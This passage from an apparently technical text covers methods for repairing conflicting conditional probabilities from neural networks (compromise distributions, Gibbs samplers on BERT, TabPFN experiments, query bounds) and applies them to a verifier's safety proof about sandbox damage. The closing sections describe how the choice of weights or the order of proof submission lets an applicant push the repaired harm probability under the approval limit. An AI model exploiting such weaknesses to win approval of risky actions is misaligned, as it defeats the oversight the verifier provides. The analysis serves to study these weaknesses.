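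Each position is reasonable for different uses. A forecaster who asks one question at a time loses little from a contradiction that nobody will ever compute. A verifier does need a joint distribution, but only over the statements in its proof. For the sandbox decision, that distribution has eight cells, which any computer can query exactly. Filling in the eight probabilities is harder. If they come from a network whose answers conflict, someone has to decide which answers to change.

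## Repairing answers after training

When a trained network's answers conflict, we can, without changing the network, replace them with the answers of a single joint distribution, which are coherent by definition. But many joint distributions could serve, so any repair method needs a rule for choosing one. Statisticians proposed such rules long before anyone applied them to neural networks.

### Compromises between conflicting conditionals

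The earlier test for two binary variables used four answers whose odds ratios were 6 in one direction and 3.5 in the other. Arnold and colleagues describe two ways to find a joint distribution that nearly fits such answers. The first is a linear program. In a perfect fit, each cell of the joint distribution equals the given conditional probability times the joint distribution's own marginal. The program minimizes the largest departure from this equality. For these four answers, the minimum is 0.014.

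The second method, from Arnold and Gokhale's *Distributions most nearly compatible with given families of conditional distributions* (1998), minimises the KL divergence from the given conditionals to those of the joint distribution, weighting every condition equally. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that, in every cell, the joint distribution's two conditional probabilities must have the same sum as the two given ones. For the cell where X and Y are both 1, the given probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and the nearest joint distribution has 0.772 and 0.628, which also sum to 1.4. An iterative algorithm finds this distribution by rescaling the cells until the sums match in all of them.

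A third approach uses sampling to get a joint distribution from conflicting conditionals. Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2000), in *Dependency Networks for Inference, Collaborative Filtering, and Data Visualization*, introduced a graphical model that stores one conditional distribution for each variable given its parents, the other variables that help to predict it. Unlike in a Bayesian network, the links can form loops, so two variables can each be a parent of the other. Learning each conditional separately is convenient but usually makes the conditionals incompatible. To get a joint distribution, one runs a Gibbs sampler on them and takes the long-run frequencies of its samples.

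As we saw earlier, those frequencies depend on the order of the updates. The table compares the results for our four answers.

| | Both are 1 | X=1 given Y=1 | X=1 given Y=0 | Y=1 given X=1 | Y=1 given X=0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's answers | none | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Sampler, X first | 0.355 | 0.743 | 0.452 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Sampler, Y first | 0.382 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.646 | 0.233 |
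| Sampler, random order | 0.368 | 0.771 | 0.426 | 0.623 | 0.267 |
| Smallest KL divergence | 0.373 | 0.772 | 0.428 | 0.628 | 0.272 |

With a fixed order, the sampler reproduces the conditionals of the variable it updates last and puts the whole correction on the other two answers. Choosing the variable at random before each update spreads the correction over all four. (The linear program happens to give the same joint distribution as the random order here.)

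Muré (2019), in *Optimal Compromise Between Incompatible Conditional Probability Distributions*, gave a reason to prefer the random order. He measures a joint distribution's misfit by combining each given conditional with the joint distribution's own marginals and adding up the squared differences between the results and the joint distribution. If the random-order sampler has only one long-run distribution, that distribution has the smallest misfit of any compromise that meets his definition. In our example, its misfit is half that of either fixed order. Muré needed this result because he was using conditionals that might be incompatible, in a model for spatial data where a joint prior was hard to choose. He notes that statisticians call this practice the "potentially incompatible Gibbs sampler", or PIGS.

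None of these rules is uniquely correct. *Study of incompatibility or near compatibility of bivariate discrete conditional probability distributions* covers many measures of divergence and gives different definitions of the most nearly compatible distribution. The choice of rule hardly matters in our example, where the last two rows of the table are almost the same, but it matters more when some conditions are rare.

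### When a sampler magnifies small errors

A retrospective on this work, *Heckerthoughts* (2023), argues that strong inconsistencies will be rare in large datasets and the learned conditionals should be "almost" consistent, because they all come from the same data, which presumably have a single underlying joint distribution. This is reasonable for simple conditionals that are each learned from plenty of data. But masked language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and their answers still conflict substantially.

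Nearly consistent conditionals can also give a sampler probabilities far from the true ones if the variables are strongly linked. Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time and differ only once in 1,000 cases. The true probability of X=1 is then 0.001 given Y=0 and 0.999 given Y=1, and the same holds for Y given X. A network gets three of these four answers right but returns 0.003 instead of 0.001 for X=1 given Y=0. The sampler is now more likely to switch from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, so this error of 0.002 raises the long-run probability of X=1 from 0.50 to 0.67.

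The sampler can also take very long to reach its long-run distribution. Sana and colleagues ran one on BERT by repeatedly hiding a random word and redrawing it. Because BERT gives every word a positive probability, exactly one long-run distribution exists, but the text stayed within one narrow range of meanings for hundreds or thousands of steps before moving to another. They also examined 200 texts, each with 90 exclamation marks among its 100 tokens. In all 200, the next step would on average have added more exclamation marks. They conclude that the time to escape such texts grows exponentially with length. A developer who stops the sampler after a practical number of steps could get probabilities that mostly reflect the starting text.

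### A joint distribution for two hidden words

In 2023, *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* avoided sampling by applying Arnold and Gokhale's method to only two words at a time. It hid two words in a sentence and used BERT to compute the distribution of each one given every possible value of the other, which took over 28,000 runs of the network per sentence. It then computed the joint distribution of the two words whose conditionals were closest to BERT's.

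One measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word, so lower is better. For two neighbouring words in SNLI, a dataset of English sentences, the smaller version of BERT had a perplexity of 74.7 when it predicted both words at once and treated them as independent. The nearest joint distribution reduced this to 21.6. A third method used the earlier formula that builds a joint distribution by walking from a reference cell. That formula is exact when the conditionals are compatible, but here its perplexity was 589. A method that assumes coherence can therefore do worse than one that treats the words as independent.

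The study also compared how well the repaired conditionals and BERT's own predicted one word given all the others, using two versions of BERT and two ways of choosing the words. Repair made the conditionals coherent on both SNLI and XSUM, a dataset of news summaries, but it improved the predictions in all four comparisons on SNLI and worsened them in all four on XSUM. With neighbouring words and the smaller BERT, for example, perplexity fell from 13.8 to 13.3 on SNLI but rose from 4.9 to 5.3 on XSUM.

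The method gives every word in the vocabulary equal weight as a condition, although nearly all of them would be absurd in a given sentence. In the SNLI example, the repair therefore preserved BERT's conditionals better for absurd words than for realistic ones. The average divergence from BERT's conditionals was 0.018 over the whole vocabulary, but 0.181 when the condition was the word that actually appeared.

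The same approach can't handle whole texts, because the joint distribution would need a cell for every possible text. *Gibbs ensembles for nearly compatible and incompatible conditional models* proposes using Gibbs sampling instead to search for the least discrepant joint distribution, so that the method can handle large datasets with many variables.

Sometimes a joint distribution matches a network's conditional answers exactly, so no compromise is necessary. Majid, Pukdee and colleagues (2025) studied when this happens in *On the Consistent Recovery of Joint Distributions from Conditionals*. For networks that can predict any subset of variables from any other, two conditions, which they call autoregressive and swap consistency, are necessary and sufficient. They show that standard designs may violate these conditions, so a repair method has to work even when no exact solution exists. Their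 experiments suggest that measuring the violations is a useful way to compare networks.

### Three sources of disagreement

Wu and colleagues treat repair as a search for the coherent projection, the joint distribution nearest to the network's answers. The remaining disagreement has the three parts described under scoring. One is irreducible incoherence, which even the best joint distribution would leave. Another comes from the limits of the chosen class of joint distributions, and the third is error from too few queries or an incomplete search.

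Our four answers about X and Y show how much these parts can differ in size. With equal weights, the nearest joint distribution has an average divergence of 0.002. The best joint distribution in which X and Y are independent gives X=1 a probability of 0.6 and Y=1 a probability of 0.45, and its divergence is 0.066. Now suppose we still assume independence but have seen only the answers given X=1 and given Y=1, so we match them by setting the probability of X=1 to 0.8 and of Y=1 to 0.6. The divergence over all four answers is then 0.141, of which 0.002 is irreducible incoherence, 0.064 comes from assuming independence and 0.075 comes from the two missing answers. Allowing dependence and asking the two missing questions would therefore remove almost all of the disagreement, while a more coherent network would hardly reduce it.

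### How many queries a repair needs

A hundred binary variables have about 6 × 10^31 full conditionals, too many to collect. Wu and colleagues proved how much a learner can infer from a limited number of answers. They consider joint distributions like the one in the belief propagation example, with one parameter for each variable and one for the link between each pair. A distribution over d variables then has d(d+1)/2 parameters, or 5,050 for a hundred variables. The learner receives the network's answers to B full conditionals and picks a joint distribution from this class.

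The theorem concerns only the query error, meaning the excess over the best joint distribution in the class. For the least favourable set of answers, the smallest expected excess that any method can guarantee is, up to constant factors, the smaller of

R√(d/B) and d²/B,

where R is a limit on the overall size of the parameters. When the second expression is smaller, doubling the number of queries halves the excess. When the first is smaller, halving the excess takes four times as many queries.

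The result is encouraging because the number of queries doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of variables. But it applies only under several restrictions:

- The network must give the same exact answer every time. The queries are drawn uniformly at random, and repeats count towards the total.
- The links must be weak. R must shrink as the number of variables grows, so even one link of fixed strength eventually breaks the limit. This restricts the joint distributions in the class, while the network's answers can be anything.
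- There must be enough variables, and the number of queries must lie between a multiple of d³ and the cube root of the number of full conditionals. If we ignore the unspecified constant, that range runs from one million to about 40 billion for a hundred variables. For 30 variables it is empty, because d³ is 27,000 and the cube root is about 2,500.

The theorem also doesn't cover computing time. The method that achieves this rate sums exponentially many terms, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that there is a fast way to compute it.

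Repairing a network's answers accurately from few queries requires some structure in those answers. Suppose the network's answer about one variable is either 0.25 or 0.75, with no pattern in how it depends on the other 29 variables. Always predicting 0.5 gives an average divergence of 0.131 from the network's answers. To guarantee an average divergence of 0.0625 or less, any method must query at least half of the 537 million possible contexts, even though a joint distribution fits all the answers exactly.

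Another problem for a safety case is that the excess is an average over all full conditionals with equal weights. The average can be small even when the error on one rare query is large, as can also happen in training.

### Repairing TabPFN's answers

Wu and colleagues also repaired the answers that a real network, TabPFN, gave about pairs of columns in a table. Each row required four kinds of prediction: column A alone, column B alone, A given each value of B, and B given each value of A. They kept the predictions for A alone and B alone fixed and searched for the joint distribution closest to the conditional predictions.

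The first attempt, which did not keep the direct predictions fixed, improved the fit to the conditionals but moved those predictions by an average total variation distance of 0.207. The researchers counted this as a failure. The second attempt kept the direct predictions fixed, but the optimisation software passed the numerical checks on only 8 of 64 rows. A new solver passed the checks on all 64 rows of a fresh test set.

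This test set came from Car, a dataset that rates cars on several features. The two columns were each car's overall rating and its safety. As a baseline, Wu and colleagues used the joint distribution that has the same direct predictions but treats the columns as independent. The average divergence from TabPFN's conditional answers was 0.504 for this baseline and 0.040 after repair, a reduction of 92%.

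The method was then tested on three splits each of two other datasets, with 64 test rows per split. On Mushroom, where the columns were edibility and cap colour, repair reduced the divergence by about 98%. On Bank Marketing, it reduced the divergence by 50% to 67%, but the initial divergence was much smaller. In one split, it fell from 0.014 to 0.006.

The drop in divergence is unsurprising because the independent distribution was among the candidates, so the best candidate couldn't do worse. Fitting only one direction and measuring the effect on the other was more informative. Fitting A given B also improved B given A on all three Mushroom splits, with no clear effect on Bank Marketing. Fitting B given A made A given B worse than the independent baseline in all six splits.

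For example, suppose half of all mushrooms are poisonous and 1% have green caps. A network answers that 90% of green mushrooms are poisonous, but also that 0.5% of poisonous mushrooms and 1.5% of edible ones are green. In a joint distribution fitted to the answers about colour, only 25% of green mushrooms are poisonous, which is further from 90% than the baseline's 50%. The answers about colour would have had to be 1.8% and 0.2% to agree with the 90%. Each was off by only 1.3 percentage points, but that was enough to reverse the conclusion because green caps are rare.

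These figures all measure agreement with TabPFN's own answers. Wu and colleagues did not check the repaired conditionals against new labels, so the 92% reduction doesn't mean predictions became more accurate. The method held the direct predictions fixed, so their accuracy stayed the same. The tests used one version of TabPFN and three datasets.

### Repairing the answers in one proof

A verifier could apply the same idea to the short list of answers that a proof uses. In the sandbox example, the limit on the probability of damage (H) was 1%. The direct answer was 0.4%, while splitting on a containment failure (C) gave about 1.2% and splitting on detection (M) gave 0.79%. The table shows the probability of H in the nearest joint distribution, with the rest of the weight divided equally among the other answers.

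| Answers repaired together | Weight on the direct answer | Probability of H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and split on C | 10% | 0.0107 | Refuse |
| Direct and split on C | 25% | 0.0091 | Approve |
| Direct and split on C | 70% | 0.0056 | Approve |
| Direct and split on M | 25% | 0.0072 | Approve |
| All seven answers | 14% | 0.0084 | Approve |

Within each row, the repaired answers are coherent, so every valid calculation gives the same result and the proof is about a distribution that exists. But the first three rows use the same four answers and differ only in the weights, so whoever sets the weights can decide whether the action goes ahead.

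Weighting questions by ordinary use, though a natural choice, makes questions about rare conditions count very little. Suppose a third of the weight goes to the direct question about H, a third to the question about C, and a third to questions about H given C or given no containment failure. If containment fails in 2% of cases, the question about harm after a failure gets less than 1% of the total weight. The repair then sets the probability of H to 0.0080 and lowers the probability of harm after a containment failure from 0.50 to 0.40. This drop reflects the question's low weight rather than any new evidence about containment failures.

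Holding the direct answers fixed, as in the TabPFN study, would keep the probability of H at 0.4% whatever the other answers were. If the direct answer is the one that underestimates the harm, this repair keeps the error and removes the contradiction that would have revealed it.

A repaired probability also does not give an upper bound on the Bayesian posterior probability of harm, because it is a compromise between the network's answers, all of which may be too low. In the earlier case where the posterior probability of harm was 2.1%, repair with equal weights would move the estimate from 1.2% to 0.91%, further from the posterior. To get a bound, a verifier still needs error margins, as it does when choosing among unrepaired estimates. Engineers can still use the projection to find and investigate the answers that changed the most.

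### Several proofs at once

Repairing each proof separately can leave the proofs in conflict. Both proofs used the same direct answer for H before the repair, but now the one that splits on C gives H a probability of 0.0091, and the one that splits on M gives it 0.0072. Each proof is now coherent, but they describe different joint distributions, so a reviewer can't combine their conclusions.

Separate repair may also leave incoherent answers unchanged. In the earlier example with three binary variables, the answers were coherent within each pair, so repairing each pair separately changes nothing. The three proofs still give a bound of 0.6 on the probability of a harm that is certain to happen. If the verifier repairs all the answers together, the three bounds sum to at least 1, so they correctly place no limit on that probability.

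A verifier could instead make each new proof respect the probabilities fixed by earlier ones. But the result would depend on which proof came first. H would stay at 0.0091 in every later proof if the first one split on C, and at 0.0072 if it split on M. An applicant who controls the order of submission could choose the lower figure. Repairing everything together avoids this, but each new proof can then change the probabilities behind approvals the verifier has already given.
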